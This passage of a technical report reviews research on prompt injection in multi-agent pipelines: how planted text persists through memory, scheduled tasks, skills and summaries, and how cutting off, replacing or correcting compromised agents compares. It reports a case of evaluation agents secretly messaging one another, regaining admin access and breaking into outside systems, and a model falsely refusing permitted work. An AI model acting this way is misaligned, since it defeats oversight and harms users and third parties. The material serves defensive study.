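The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points. "Fresh start" is the new model's result when it worked on the same tasks alone from the beginning.

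| Switch | Fresh start | Full history and files | Files only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Opus 4.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to the stronger Sol | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to the weaker Haiku 4.5 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to the weaker Luna | 63.6 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

A stronger replacement did best with a fresh start, which is also the safer option. For the Claude pair, starting fresh also cost less, at $0.90 per task including the abandoned work, compared with $1.61 for continuing with the full history.

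Fallback agents are often weaker than the agents they replace, though, and the weaker models lost 11 and 17 points when they started fresh. Keeping only the files recovered about half of the loss for the Claude pair and about two-thirds for the GPT pair. But an infection can spread through files as well as messages, so a quarantine may have to exclude the files too.

The loss also depends on how much work the old agent had done. Reader 3 spends six seconds on an invoice, so starting that invoice again takes six seconds. An agent halfway through a long task loses much more time if it has to start over.

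A short summary can be a good compromise during an ordinary interruption. A separate study, also named *ContinuityBench*, stopped agents partway through tasks and then resumed them. Interruptions cut the average success rate from 41.7% to 28.0%. In 11 of 18 comparisons, agents given a structured summary did better than agents given the summary plus the full action history. This is close to an even split, but it shows that more history isn't reliably better.

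The summary's contents also matter. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared task board on which an agent leaves itself a note before it stops to wait. In a small simulated test, this note could replace the agent's history only when it listed the facts the agent needed.

During a quarantine, the summary has to come from a trustworthy source. If reader 3 writes it, the summary may pass on the planted instructions. If the replacement writes it, as in one of the conditions Ganz and colleagues tested, the replacement first has to read the whole suspect history. A list of the needed facts, such as the invoice ID, the number of pages and the supplier's account on file, avoids both problems if ordinary software can fill it in from the orchestrator's own records.

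### Hot, warm and cold standbys

A standby is a component that waits to take over from the active one. arc42, a guide to software architecture, distinguishes three kinds by how ready they are. A hot standby processes the same inputs as the active component all the time. A warm standby is running and receives a copy of the active component's state at intervals. A cold standby stays off until it is needed.

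The guide mainly compares them by speed and cost. For quarantine, what they know matters at least as much.

| Standby | Takes over in | Running cost | State it holds | After the old agent reads planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | milliseconds | roughly double, since it repeats all the work | everything, up to date | has read the text too |
| Warm | seconds | an idle agent, plus regular copying | the latest checkpoint | may hold the text if the checkpoint is recent |
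| Cold | minutes | almost nothing until it starts | none | clean, unless someone hands over the history |

A database is the standard example of a hot standby. QNX's *Achieving hot standby* describes feeding every transaction on the main database to the standby as well, which keeps the two identical. A hot standby for reader 3 would likewise read every invoice that reader 3 reads, including the one with the planted text. It would be ready to take over within milliseconds, but the planted text might have infected it too. Using a different model for the standby might help, since the text may not work on both.

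The times in the table come from ordinary software, and the gap between warm and cold can be smaller for agents. If the company uses a provider's model, the provider already has it running, so a cold start only means launching the program that calls it. If the company runs its own model, keeping a standby ready takes more resources. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on failures during model training, notes that a standby ready to serve needs access to as much graphics-processor memory as the model takes up.

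A cold standby starts clean only if the software gives it clean inputs. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a system that creates a new agent when the old one exceeds a time limit or repeatedly fails checks by other agents. After each failed check, the system adds the rejected answer and the criticism to the request before asking again. In the published procedure, the replacement then receives this longer request, including the old agent's rejected answers.

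Handing over the conversation makes sense when the old agent was merely bad at the task, because the new one can avoid its mistakes. In the invoice pipeline, though, it would give the replacement the attacker's account number and anything else reader 3 had written. So the orchestrator should keep an unaltered copy of each original request and start the replacement from that.

An equivalent model can be the best replacement during an outage but a poor one after a quarantine, because it is probably open to the same planted text. For outages, Salesforce fails over to an equivalent model hosted on Microsoft's cloud, which avoids most of the changes in behaviour that a different model would bring.

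For reader 3, a cold standby looks like the best choice because few invoices pile up while it starts, and it needs nothing from reader 3's history. A warm standby makes more sense for an agent with hours of work behind it, if the operator can restore a checkpoint from before the agent read the planted text. Until investigators know when that was, an earlier checkpoint is safer but loses more work.

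## Cut off, replace or correct: what each does to task accuracy

Metere's experiment timed the removal of an agent but didn't score the remaining agents' answers. Other teams have measured accuracy in groups of agents that discuss questions, and have tried three responses to a compromised agent: cutting its links to the other agents, replacing it with a copy of a healthy one, and correcting its behaviour while it keeps working.

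In most of these tests, every agent answers the same question, reads the answers of the agents linked to it and revises its own, usually for three rounds. The answer that most agents give becomes the group's answer. Some agents are attackers from the start, and the attacks are of three kinds:

- Prompt injection: the attacker's instructions tell it to argue for a wrong answer. The questions come from standard tests such as CSQA (common sense) and GSM8K (school mathematics).
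- Tool attack: a tool's reply contains a planted command, such as an order to give a stranger access to the user's smart lock, and the attacker passes it on.
- Memory attack: the attacker's memory contains false passages, and it tries to convince the other agents of what they say.

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of agents that end up giving a wrong answer or following the planted command.

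### Cutting the agent's links

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe software that works as follows:

1. After each round, the software converts the agents' messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and records who sent what to whom.
2. A graph neural network, a model that learns from the links between items as well as from the items, estimates the probability that each agent is compromised.
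3. The software removes the outgoing links of every agent it flags. In the next round, a flagged agent can still read other agents' messages, but no other agent receives its own.

The links between agents mattered a lot in the tool attacks. Wang and colleagues used only planted commands that had failed against GPT-4o-mini directly. When attacker agents relayed the same commands, the attack success rate among GPT-4o-mini agents reached 26–48% after three rounds, depending on how the agents were linked. Cutting the flagged agents' links kept the rate at about 3–4%. The method was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked in larger ones, reducing the rate from 51% to 12% in a group of 65.

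Cutting links didn't always help. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in all four layouts tested. In the star layout, their success rate rose from 17% to 25%. The paper doesn't explain why. If the detector flagged healthy agents by mistake, the group would have lost answers that countered the attack.

G-Safeguard's detector also needs labelled examples of attacks, which a company may not have. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains its detector on normal conversations only. It simulates attacks by adding random noise to some agents' number lists, and trains the network to separate those agents from the rest. In use, an agent's score depends on how little it resembles the others on average. *BlindGuard* then cuts a flagged agent's links in both directions.

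In the invoice pipeline, this score could compare the four readers with one another, but not with the payment agent, whose messages always look different from theirs. It would also fail if planted text had infected three of the readers, because the healthy one would then be the outlier.

Neither method repairs agents that the attacker has already influenced. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker has already compromised some other agents by the time their software identifies it.

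### Replacing the attacker and cleaning up after it

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats infected agents as a separate problem from the attackers. An infected agent is one that the attacker doesn't control directly, but that answered correctly at first and wrongly later. In one experiment, the attackers acted for one round before any defence began. When the defence dealt only with the attackers, the final attack success rate was 11 percentage points higher in the memory attack and 30 points higher in the tool attack than when it also dealt with the infected agents.

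The same could happen in the invoice pipeline if reader 3 copied the planted text into a record and the checker followed it. The checker would then keep approving payments to the attacker's account even after reader 3 was quarantined.

INFA-Guard, the January 2026 system, handles the two groups differently:

1. A detector gives each agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for being infected. It considers how the agent's messages have changed since the previous round as well as what they say now.
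2. The software compares the scores with the map of links. An infection has to come from a neighbour, so an apparently infected agent with no suspicious neighbours is either a false alarm or a sign of a missed source. If the agent is far from any known attacker and its score isn't rising, the software clears it. Otherwise, it flags the most suspicious neighbour.
3. The software overwrites each attacker with a copy of the healthy-looking agent that has the lowest attacker score. The copy includes that agent's model, role, memory and tools.
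4. Infected agents stay in the group, but another language model rewrites their replies to remove malicious or misleading content.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later retested G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard while evaluating its own method. It followed the INFA-Guard test procedure and also used GPT-4o-mini agents. The table shows attack success rates (%) after three rounds in randomly linked groups.

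| Attack | Tested by | No defence | Cutting (G-Safeguard) | Replacing (INFA-Guard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Zhou and colleagues | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |
| Memory | Yan and colleagues | 45.7 | 18.3 | 12.3 |
| Tool | Zhou and colleagues | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Tool | Yan and colleagues | 48.3 | 25.3 | 17.7 |
| Prompt injection (CSQA) | Zhou and colleagues | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Prompt injection (CSQA) | Yan and colleagues | 44.7 | 27.3 | 28.7 |

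Replacing agents worked better than cutting them off against memory and tool attacks in both tests, so that advantage is probably real, but its size is much less certain. INFA-Guard's developers reported that it reduced the success of tool attacks by 97%, but the reduction in the second test was only 63%. On CSQA, replacing agents showed no advantage over cutting them off in the second test. Each team had a reason to want its own method to look best, so the true effect may be somewhere between their results.

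The comparison is also uneven because INFA-Guard had help from a stronger model and G-Safeguard did not. In INFA-Guard's own tests, GPT-4o did the rewriting, while the agents used the weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o was instructed to give the correct answer, taking the other agents' replies into account, so some of the improvement may come from a better model answering the question.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the replacing and rewriting steps, the attack success rate rose to 12.9%, and the share of tasks on which the group withstood the attack fell to 86.5%. Removing any other component had a smaller effect. Their discussion suggests that this version cut links instead. Because the test removed both steps together, it can't separate the benefit of replacing attackers from that of rewriting replies.

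INFA-Guard's own model calls added a modest amount of processing, equal to 7.2% of the agents' input text and 9.3% of their output text. The cost would rise by a larger percentage because INFA-Guard uses GPT-4o, which costs more per word than the agents' GPT-4o-mini.

### Correcting the agent from inside

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, neither remove nor replace a compromised agent. Their system, AcMAS, changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

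1. During normal runs, the software records the activations in the model's last layer at the end of each response. It averages them into a profile of normal work. About 50 runs are enough for a good profile.
2. When an agent responds later, the software measures how far its activations point away from the profile. It flags the agent if this distance, $\delta$, exceeds 0.12.
3. It moves a flagged agent's activations towards the profile and has the model write the response again.

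If $h$ is the agent's activations and $\mu$ is the profile, the corrected activations are

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda(\mu - h), \qquad \lambda = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\delta - 0.12}{0.35 - 0.12}\right)$$

An agent at a distance of 0.20 gets $\lambda \approx 0.35$, so the software moves its activations about a third of the way to the profile. At a distance of 0.35 or more, the software replaces the activations with the profile.

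The method needs direct access to the model's activations, which providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers for their commercial models. A company would have to run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on machines it controls. The main tests used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

Xu and colleagues made their attacks harder to notice than those in the earlier tests. For CSQA and GSM8K, they injected false information written in the same style as ordinary input. For HotPotQA, a test whose questions require several facts, they put false facts in agents' memories. Up to 40% of the agents were attackers. The tests of scale used 8 to 80 agents, and the HotPotQA test used five agents with different jobs.

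The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For HotPotQA, an answer had to match the reference exactly.

| Condition | CSQA | GSM8K | HotPotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.1 |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
| Cutting (G-Safeguard) | 78.9 | 63.9 | 35.5 |
| Cutting (BlindGuard) | 73.5 | 58.1 | 33.2 |
| Correcting (AcMAS) | 98.6 | 81.3 | 61.9 |

Correction restored nearly all the lost accuracy, while cutting off left a gap of about 20 points or more on every test. But the CSQA questions may have been unusually easy for these agents. In the G-Safeguard tests, which used other models, the error rate on CSQA was 19–34% before any discussion.

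The group of agents tested on HotPotQA most closely resembles a pipeline. One agent identifies the people and things in the question, and others find documents, select evidence, draw intermediate conclusions and write the answer. G-Safeguard's cuts lowered this group's score by 43% from its normal level, compared with 20% on CSQA and 23% on GSM8K.

Xu and colleagues illustrate why with a three-agent example. The agents must name the country where the author of the novel behind the *Lord of the Rings* film was born. The first agent identifies J. R. R. Tolkien, the second looks up his birthplace and the third names the country. Someone has planted a false note in the second agent's memory, giving the birthplace as England. If the software cuts off the second agent, the third has no birthplace to work with. If the software corrects the second agent instead, the third gets Bloemfontein and answers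 South Africa.

With G-Safeguard, roughly two-thirds of the lost accuracy on HotPotQA came from missing answers and a third from less accurate answers. The share of tasks that produced any answer fell from 96% to 68%. If the remaining answers had been as accurate as usual, the score would have fallen from 62.1 to about 44, but it fell to 35.5.

### How much of the loss comes from cutting itself?

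The table above doesn't isolate how much accuracy is lost by cutting agents off, because each method used its own detector. On CSQA, G-Safeguard's detector caught 82% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy agents. Some of the lost accuracy must therefore come from attackers it missed and healthy agents it cut off.

G-Safeguard's detector did even worse when agents worked at their own pace instead of in rounds, catching 55% of attackers and flagging 45% of healthy agents. AcMAS caught 94% and flagged 5% under the same conditions. The invoice pipeline has no rounds either, so a detector like G-Safeguard's might cut off one or two of the three healthy readers.

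A fairer comparison keeps the detector the same and changes only the response, as Xu and colleagues did on HotPotQA. When AcMAS cut off flagged agents instead of correcting them, the share of tasks with an answer fell from 98% to 68%, and the attack success rate rose from 5% to 15%. The paper reports the same 68% and 15% for G-Safeguard, whose detector was far less accurate. Either the better detector made no difference when flagged agents were cut off, or one pair of figures is wrong.

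The other such comparison comes from Yan and colleagues. Their system, PropGuard, repairs the origin of the problem and repeats the work that depended on it:

1. It records every agent's messages, memory, tool results and responses in each round, and gives each of these steps a risk score.
2. Starting from the riskiest steps, a small language model follows the links between agents and rounds to find where harmful content may have come from or gone.
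3. Another model decides which of these steps are harmful and whether the cause was a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself.
4. The software repairs the earliest harmful steps, for example by cleaning a memory or having the agent write its response again.
5. It then reruns all the later steps that depended on them, in order.

The team compared the full system with a version that cut links instead of repairing the source. The figures are the percentage of tasks on which the group gave the right answer or resisted the harmful command.

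| Attack | No defence | Cutting | Repairing and rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 51.7 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Memory | 53.3 | 85.0 | 93.3 |
| Prompt injection (CSQA) | 55.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |

Cutting off the agent lost 7 to 10 percentage points, far less than the 30-point fall in completed tasks on HotPotQA. The published percentages are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that each attack was tested on 60 tasks. If so, each gap is only four to six tasks. Any one of the gaps could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction.

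The agents' roles may explain the difference between 10 points and 30. The agents in the PropGuard tests mostly did the same job, so the others could still answer when the software cut one off. In the HotPotQA group, no other agent did the missing agent's job.

A mistaken repair does less harm than a mistaken cut. In one memory attack on a group of eight agents, PropGuard found all three attackers but also blamed a healthy agent. The healthy agent rewrote its response, and the group still reached the right answer. However, PropGuard took longer per task than the simpler methods that only cut links.

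### Applying the results to invoices

Each team tested its own method, mostly on small groups of agents running models that are now outdated. No one has compared correction directly with INFA-Guard's replacement or PropGuard's repair. The methods' ranking is therefore less useful to the invoice company than the reasons for their results.

One reason is voting. Suppose five agents each answer a question correctly 75% of the time, independently of one another, and take a majority vote. The group is right about 90% of the time, and still about 84% of the time after losing two agents. If each agent instead did one step of a job, losing any of them would leave the job unfinished.

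The four readers fall between these cases. They don't vote, because each reads different invoices, but any of them can do another's work. Cutting off reader 3 should therefore reduce capacity but barely lower accuracy, provided the orchestrator sends reader 3's invoices to the other readers.

A missing answer also lowers these accuracy scores as much as a wrong one, but for the invoice company a late payment usually costs far less than a payment to a thief. So cutting off a suspect agent can be the right choice even when it produces fewer correct results than correction does.

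#### Copying a healthy agent

INFA-Guard's replacement rule works in a discussion group because any agent can take any other's place. In the invoice pipeline, the checker might have the lowest attacker score. The software would then replace reader 3 with a copy that had the checker's role and tools and couldn't read invoices. The company could allow copies only between agents with the same role, but it has only one payment agent, so that agent couldn't be replaced this way.

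The copied agent may also be infected. Suppose reader 1 has read the same planted text as reader 3, but still looks healthy because the instructions apply only to very large invoices. If the software replaces reader 3's memory with a copy of reader 1's, two of the four readers are still infected, but the company believes it has solved the problem. Half of all invoices would then go to readers that follow the attacker's instructions.

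INFA-Guard ranks the agents it considers healthy by their attacker scores alone, so it could rank an infected agent that the detector missed as the safest to copy. Similar detectors have misranked agents. In the PropGuard memory attack described above, honest agents that the attackers had influenced initially received higher risk scores than the attackers did.

The company has little to gain from copying a running reader, because the copy's only advantage over a cold standby is the running reader's memory. An agent joining a discussion group needs a memory of the debate so far, but a reader can start each invoice without such a memory.

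Rewriting replies also works less well in the invoice pipeline than in a discussion group. In a discussion group, the rewriting model can compare an infected agent's answer with several others. In the pipeline, only one reader has read each invoice, so the rewriting model has no other record to compare. It would have to open the invoice itself, which would expose it to any planted text.

#### Correcting a reader

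AcMAS would be fast enough for invoices. Checking a response took about 3 milliseconds, and correcting one took 185 milliseconds, about an eighth of the time the model needed to write it. But each role would need its own profile, because a profile built on CSQA initially flagged every healthy agent on a different task.

Whether correction restores accuracy may also depend on where the right answer comes from. A model may have learned Tolkien's birthplace in training, so moving it back towards normal work could bring that fact out, but it won't have learned a supplier's account number. If the invoice is genuine and the false number is in reader 3's memory, correction might lead reader 3 to use the number on the invoice. But if the attacker has forged the invoice, even a healthy reader will copy the false number. Xu and colleagues didn't test tasks in which the correct answer existed only in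 a document the attacker controlled.

Correction leaves the suspect agent with its credentials, tools and links, so it isn't a quarantine either. The company relies on the software to catch every bad response, and in the tests, 2–5% of attacks still succeeded. If an attacker targeted all 480 invoices that reader 3 handles in an hour and the same rate applied, about 10 to 24 would come out with the wrong account number. Xu and colleagues leave open how well the method would withstand an attacker who shifts an agent's activations gradually.

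PropGuard's approach fits the pipeline better because it can be used during a quarantine. While reader 3 is cut off, another reader can produce a new record from the original invoice, and the orchestrator can rerun the checker on it. The rerun should stop before the payment agent if a payment may already have been sent.

Correction could still be useful when an alarm is too weak to justify a quarantine. If the company runs its own open-weight readers, it could have the suspect reader process an invoice twice, once normally and once with its activations corrected. If the account numbers in the two records differ, the orchestrator can hold the payment and ask a person to check the invoice.

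## How an infection reaches the replacement agent

Reader 3's replacement starts as a new process, but it needs text to work from, and reader 3 may have read or written some of that text. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, divide an agent's context, which is everything its model receives at one step, into five parts:

- System prompt: the agent's standing instructions, which the software assembles from files.
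- Dialogue: the conversation so far in the current session.
- Long-term memory: notes the agent has saved for itself. The software adds them to the system prompt in every session.
- Scheduled tasks: jobs the agent has written down to do later. A timer wakes the agent, by default every 30 minutes, to carry them out with no user present.
- Latest tool output: for a reader, the text of the invoice it has just opened.

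A new session clears only the dialogue and the tool output. Planted text arrives as tool output, so it normally disappears with the session unless the agent has copied it into its memory or schedule. If reader 3 has done this, a replacement that takes over its files also gets the planted text.

### Harm after the attacker has left

Xu and colleagues built a benchmark, CarryoverBench, to measure how often this happens. It has 101 attack tasks across 12 jobs for a personal assistant, such as bank transfers, email and travel booking. In each task, the attacker places text once in something the assistant reads and then has no further access. In 35 tasks, the harm has to happen immediately. In 30, the attacker uses the text to try to make the assistant create a scheduled task, and in 36 to make it save a note in memory. The benchmark uses fixed rules to check whether the assistant saved the text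 and whether it later caused the harm, for example by sending private data to the attacker's address.

The scheduled and memory tasks continue for five more sessions. Each session starts a new agent with an empty conversation and the old agent's files, so the sessions are a good test of a replacement that runs on the same model. The table gives percentages of all the tasks in each group.

| Model | Schedule: text saved | Harm in 1st later session | Harm in 5th | Memory: text saved | Harm in 1st later session | Harm in 5th |
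|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 30.6 | 36.1 |
| GLM-5 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The models differed greatly in how often they saved the text. Once they had saved it, the danger hardly declined, and no figure changed by more than two tasks between the first and fifth later sessions. That makes sense, because the files stay the same and each new agent starts from almost the same input.

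Saved text also led to harm most of the time. For every model, at least 89% of the saved scheduled tasks caused harm in one or more of the five sessions. For notes in memory, the share was 44% with GLM-5 and 79–100% with the other models, although GPT-5.4's figures rest on only one scheduled task and three notes. GLM-5 did better on notes because it hesitated to send anything to an unfamiliar outside address without asking the user. In one case it also abandoned the legitimate work, claiming that it couldn't publish posts although it had done so in the previous session.

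One of the memory cases resembles invoice fraud. A shopping assistant running on Qwen read a product page containing a planted note about a new payment address and saved it to memory. In the next session, the user asked only for one more small order. The assistant entered the attacker's address as the payee and explained that it was following the standing note in its memory. It never reopened the product page, so a monitor that checked only that session's incoming text would have found nothing wrong.

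Notes in memory did harm only when the later request resembled the original one. In a follow-up test with GLM-5 and Qwen, 20 of 34 saved notes led to harm when the user repeated the original request, and the same number did when the user reworded it. None did when the user asked for something else, even in the same field. Xu and colleagues therefore treat their memory figures as an upper bound for a personal assistant, whose user asks for many different things. A replacement reader keeps doing the same job as reader 3, so the invoice company should probably expect results closer to the higher figures.

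### Crash recovery brings the old state back

Crash-recovery software is designed to preserve the state that a quarantine treats as suspect. *Wactorz*, described by Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026), is an open-source system for agents that run for months alongside cameras, meters and household devices. Each agent saves its state as it works. When one crashes, a supervisor program restarts only that agent and reloads its saved state. If the same error keeps occurring, a language model rewrites the agent's code. The system also keeps a list of its agents, so all of them restart after a reboot.

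In a demonstration, an agent counted the people in a camera's view. The user had deliberately asked it to divide by zero when the count reached 10, and it failed three times in four seconds. The language model removed the division, and the count continued with 10, 11 and 12.

This is a good result after a crash, because a count that restarted from zero would be wrong. After a quarantine, the same procedure would restart reader 3 with its notes, including any that came from the attacker. The invoice company therefore has to tell its supervisor about the quarantine, or the supervisor may treat the reader as crashed and restart it.

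Kasnesis and colleagues also warn that "a repair restores liveness, not intent". The user in the demonstration had asked for the division, but the repaired agent ran without doing what the user wanted. A replacement agent could likewise run and still pay the wrong supplier.

When Wactorz moves an agent off a remote machine, it restarts the agent from the main machine's own copy of the program, never from code the remote machine sends back. This practice is worth copying, although Wactorz still transfers the agent's state. Kasnesis and colleagues report a single demonstration and no systematic measurements, so it isn't known how often the repairs work.

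### Forwarded history and saved instructions

The simplest way to inform a replacement is to forward the old agent's conversation, and the ContinuityBench tests showed how reliably this carries a fact from the first message to a new model. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably it also carries an attack, using 1,896 cases on seven models with simulated tools. In most cases, an agent encountered planted content during one request, and the harm could occur only during a later, innocent request. The content stayed in the conversation history, in memory or in skills, which are reusable instructions that an agent loads for particular jobs.

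The planted content was an instruction to do something harmful later, an instruction the agent could follow only after getting more information from the user, or a false fact, such as the wrong product ID. The table gives the percentage of cases that ended in harm, averaged over the seven models.

| Planted content | Harm within the same request | Later, through history | Later, through memory | Later, through skills |
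|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 |
| Instruction needing more information | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 |
| False fact | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 |

Passing a test against immediate attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist later ones. False facts in the history were the most dangerous combination, and they are also the most worrying for a pipeline that pays invoices. An agent may notice that nobody asked for a planted command, but if it receives a false account number, it will pay the wrong account while doing exactly what the user asked.

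Harm through conversation history became less common as the conversation went on. When Li and colleagues lengthened the gap to 20 requests in a test with false facts, the rate of harm through history fell from 63% to 41%, while the rate through skills fell only from 69% to 63%. This suggests that an old conversation is a somewhat weaker route than an old skill file.

Simulated tools may behave differently from real ones, so the team repeated part of the test in OpenCode, a real agent framework, with working files, databases and web requests. About 40% of 150 cases ended in harm with each of two models.

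Skills are among the configuration files that define an agent's role. If a company copies reader 3's whole folder to make an exact replica, the software will load anything reader 3 added to those files as standing instructions. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentWorm* that an infection in an agent's configuration survived restarts, and that sandbox isolation, which confines what the agent can reach, stopped it completely. It is safer to install the replica from the company's own master copy and leave reader 3's folder untouched for investigators.

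### Summaries that pass the filter

*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether summarizing an agent's history to keep only the useful part also removes the harmful part. The harmful content in the study is hostility rather than planted instructions.

One study used GPT-4o mini to simulate 200 pairs of online discussions. The two discussions in a pair differed only in whether the first agent to reply was hostile or constructive. Later agents had neutral instructions and received a running summary of the discussion plus the message they were answering. A classifier scored every text for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for an alarm.

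Although every summary passed, later messages scored 0.141 on average after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. A summary could leave out the insults but still describe the discussion as a fight, which the next agent then joined.

Some of that difference came from the message the agents were answering. When they had only the summary, the gap was 0.097. In the same study, the effect of the summary alone was just 0.012 when averaged over all the later messages. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only about 0.015 even without any defence. The effect is real, but its size is uncertain. A hostile tone may also spread differently from an instruction.

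The tests of whether to clean text before or after it is summarised are more useful to an operator. When Wang and colleagues rewrote finished summaries that the classifier flagged as toxic, the gap fell only to 0.086, because the classifier found no toxicity in most of the summaries. The gap fell below 0.001 when they removed or rewrote toxic messages before the software summarised them.

In the invoice pipeline, a summary of reader 3's work might include the line "supplier has moved to a new bank". A filter that looks for commands would pass this line because it is a statement. Before any model summarises reader 3's work, the company should therefore remove everything reader 3 read or wrote after the suspected exposure.

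### Schedules and shared stores

Scheduled tasks are easy to overlook because they may be outside the agent. In Nanobot, the agent software used for the main CarryoverBench tests, the timer wakes the same agent that wrote the schedule. If the replacement inherits the schedule, it could carry out a planted task within half an hour, before it has read any suspicious invoices. In another system, Hermes, the scheduler starts a new agent for each job, so a planted job could keep producing new agents while reader 3 is in quarantine. The company should suspend every job that reader 3 created as soon as the alarm sounds, and recreate the legitimate ones from its own list.

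Shared stores are harder still, since several agents use them and nobody wants to shut them down. In July 2026, OpenAI had to rebuild one. Agents in its cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work separately, but they had been leaving one another messages in an internal service that supplied software packages. Their activity caused an outage late on 4 July. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses it knew of, and evaluations resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild cleared the messages only as a side effect, because the response leaders didn't yet understand their importance. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. They ran on a model that had gone through training while the old board existed, so rebuilding the store didn't remove the behaviour. On 19 July,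 agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator access.

Between those dates, agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible on 25 July. It also paused some other training for two weeks, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The incident accounts for only part of this. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the extra safeguards to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capability.

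The invoice company would make this mistake if it cleared reader 3's folder but left reader 3's entries in a memory that all four readers share. The replacement would then read those entries when it processes its first invoice. A smaller version of the mistake is to leave the infecting invoice in the message queue, which can deliver it again to whichever reader next requests an invoice.

If the replacement runs on the same model as reader 3, another invoice with the same planted text could compromise it too, even if it started clean and received nothing from reader 3.

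### How far back to restore

A checkpoint is clean if it is older than the agent's first exposure to the planted text. The first visible misbehaviour is a poor guide to when that exposure happened. In tests by Li and colleagues, agents saved something to memory in 84% of the cases with a planted instruction, but did harm at the next request in 32%. With one model, Qwen3.5-Plus, 41% of the instructions that reached memory led to harm at the first opportunity, and the total rose to 86% after a second opportunity in a fresh session. An infected agent can therefore produce correct work for some time, and its checkpoints from that period are infected too.

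Suppose each reader keeps notes on how suppliers lay out their invoices, and the orchestrator saves a copy of these notes every hour. Monitoring flags reader 3 at 16:00, and the reader's first false record dates from 15:20, but it could have read the planted text at any time since it started work at 08:00. The company has to choose a cut-off time, restore the last notes saved before that time, and discard everything reader 3 produced after it.

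Reader 3 handles 480 invoices an hour, so each hour of its work that is in doubt adds 480 invoices to reread. With a replacement in place, the four readers have spare capacity for 8 invoices a minute, or 480 an hour, so rereading that work uses all of the stage's spare capacity for an hour. A fifth reader would raise the spare capacity to 18 invoices a minute.

| Cut-off | Invoices to reread | Time with four readers | Time with five readers |
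|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | 480 | 1 hour | 27 minutes |
| 14:00 | 960 | 2 hours | 53 minutes |
| 12:00 | 1,920 | 4 hours | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 08:00 | 3,840 | 8 hours | 3 hours 33 minutes |

The restored notes may be up to an hour older than the cut-off, because the orchestrator saves them only once an hour. Restoring them loses some notes but no records, since reader 3's records from before the cut-off are still good.

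Whether to go all the way back depends on how the cost of redoing an hour's work compares with the loss it would prevent. Suppose each of the eight hours is equally likely to contain the first exposure. Moving the cut-off back by an hour then lowers the chance that the replacement starts infected by 12.5 percentage points. If rereading an invoice costs 5 cents, redoing the hour's work costs $24. If an infected replacement would send one payment of $5,000 to a thief before anyone noticed, moving the cut-off back an hour saves $625 on average. On these figures, the company should restore the 08:00 notes or start with none.

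If an hour of an agent's work costs more than $625 to redo, then by the same calculation a recent checkpoint is the better choice instead, and spending money to find out when the agent was exposed becomes more worthwhile. A dated log of every change to the agent's memory, with the document it had open at the time, might narrow the possible time of exposure from eight hours to a few minutes, which would save reader 3 thousands of rereadings.

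Restoring a checkpoint cleans only what the checkpoint contains, so the company has to clean shared memory and scheduled jobs separately. Rereading the documents also requires the precautions described earlier, since the infecting invoice is probably among them.

### Warning the replacement

If the company can't find a clean checkpoint, it may be tempted to give the replacement agent the suspect files with a warning. Xu and colleagues tested three defences of this kind on Qwen, GLM-5 and Claude, and all three worked mainly by making agents less likely to save planted text in the first place.

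One defence added general safety principles to the system prompt. It cut harm through scheduled tasks from 40% to 3% on GLM-5. On Claude, it stopped all the attacks through scheduled tasks or memory, but the model's score on legitimate work fell by 9 points. On Qwen, harm through memory rose from 53% to 72%. Another defence told agents that they could inspect, edit or delete suspicious entries in their own files, but no agent edited or deleted anything over five later sessions.

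The third labeled the memory and schedule as untrusted data. The overall rate of harm fell from 67% to 48% on Qwen, from 24% to 12% on GLM-5 and from 17% to 3% on Claude. But once an agent had saved the text, the label rarely changed what the agent did later.

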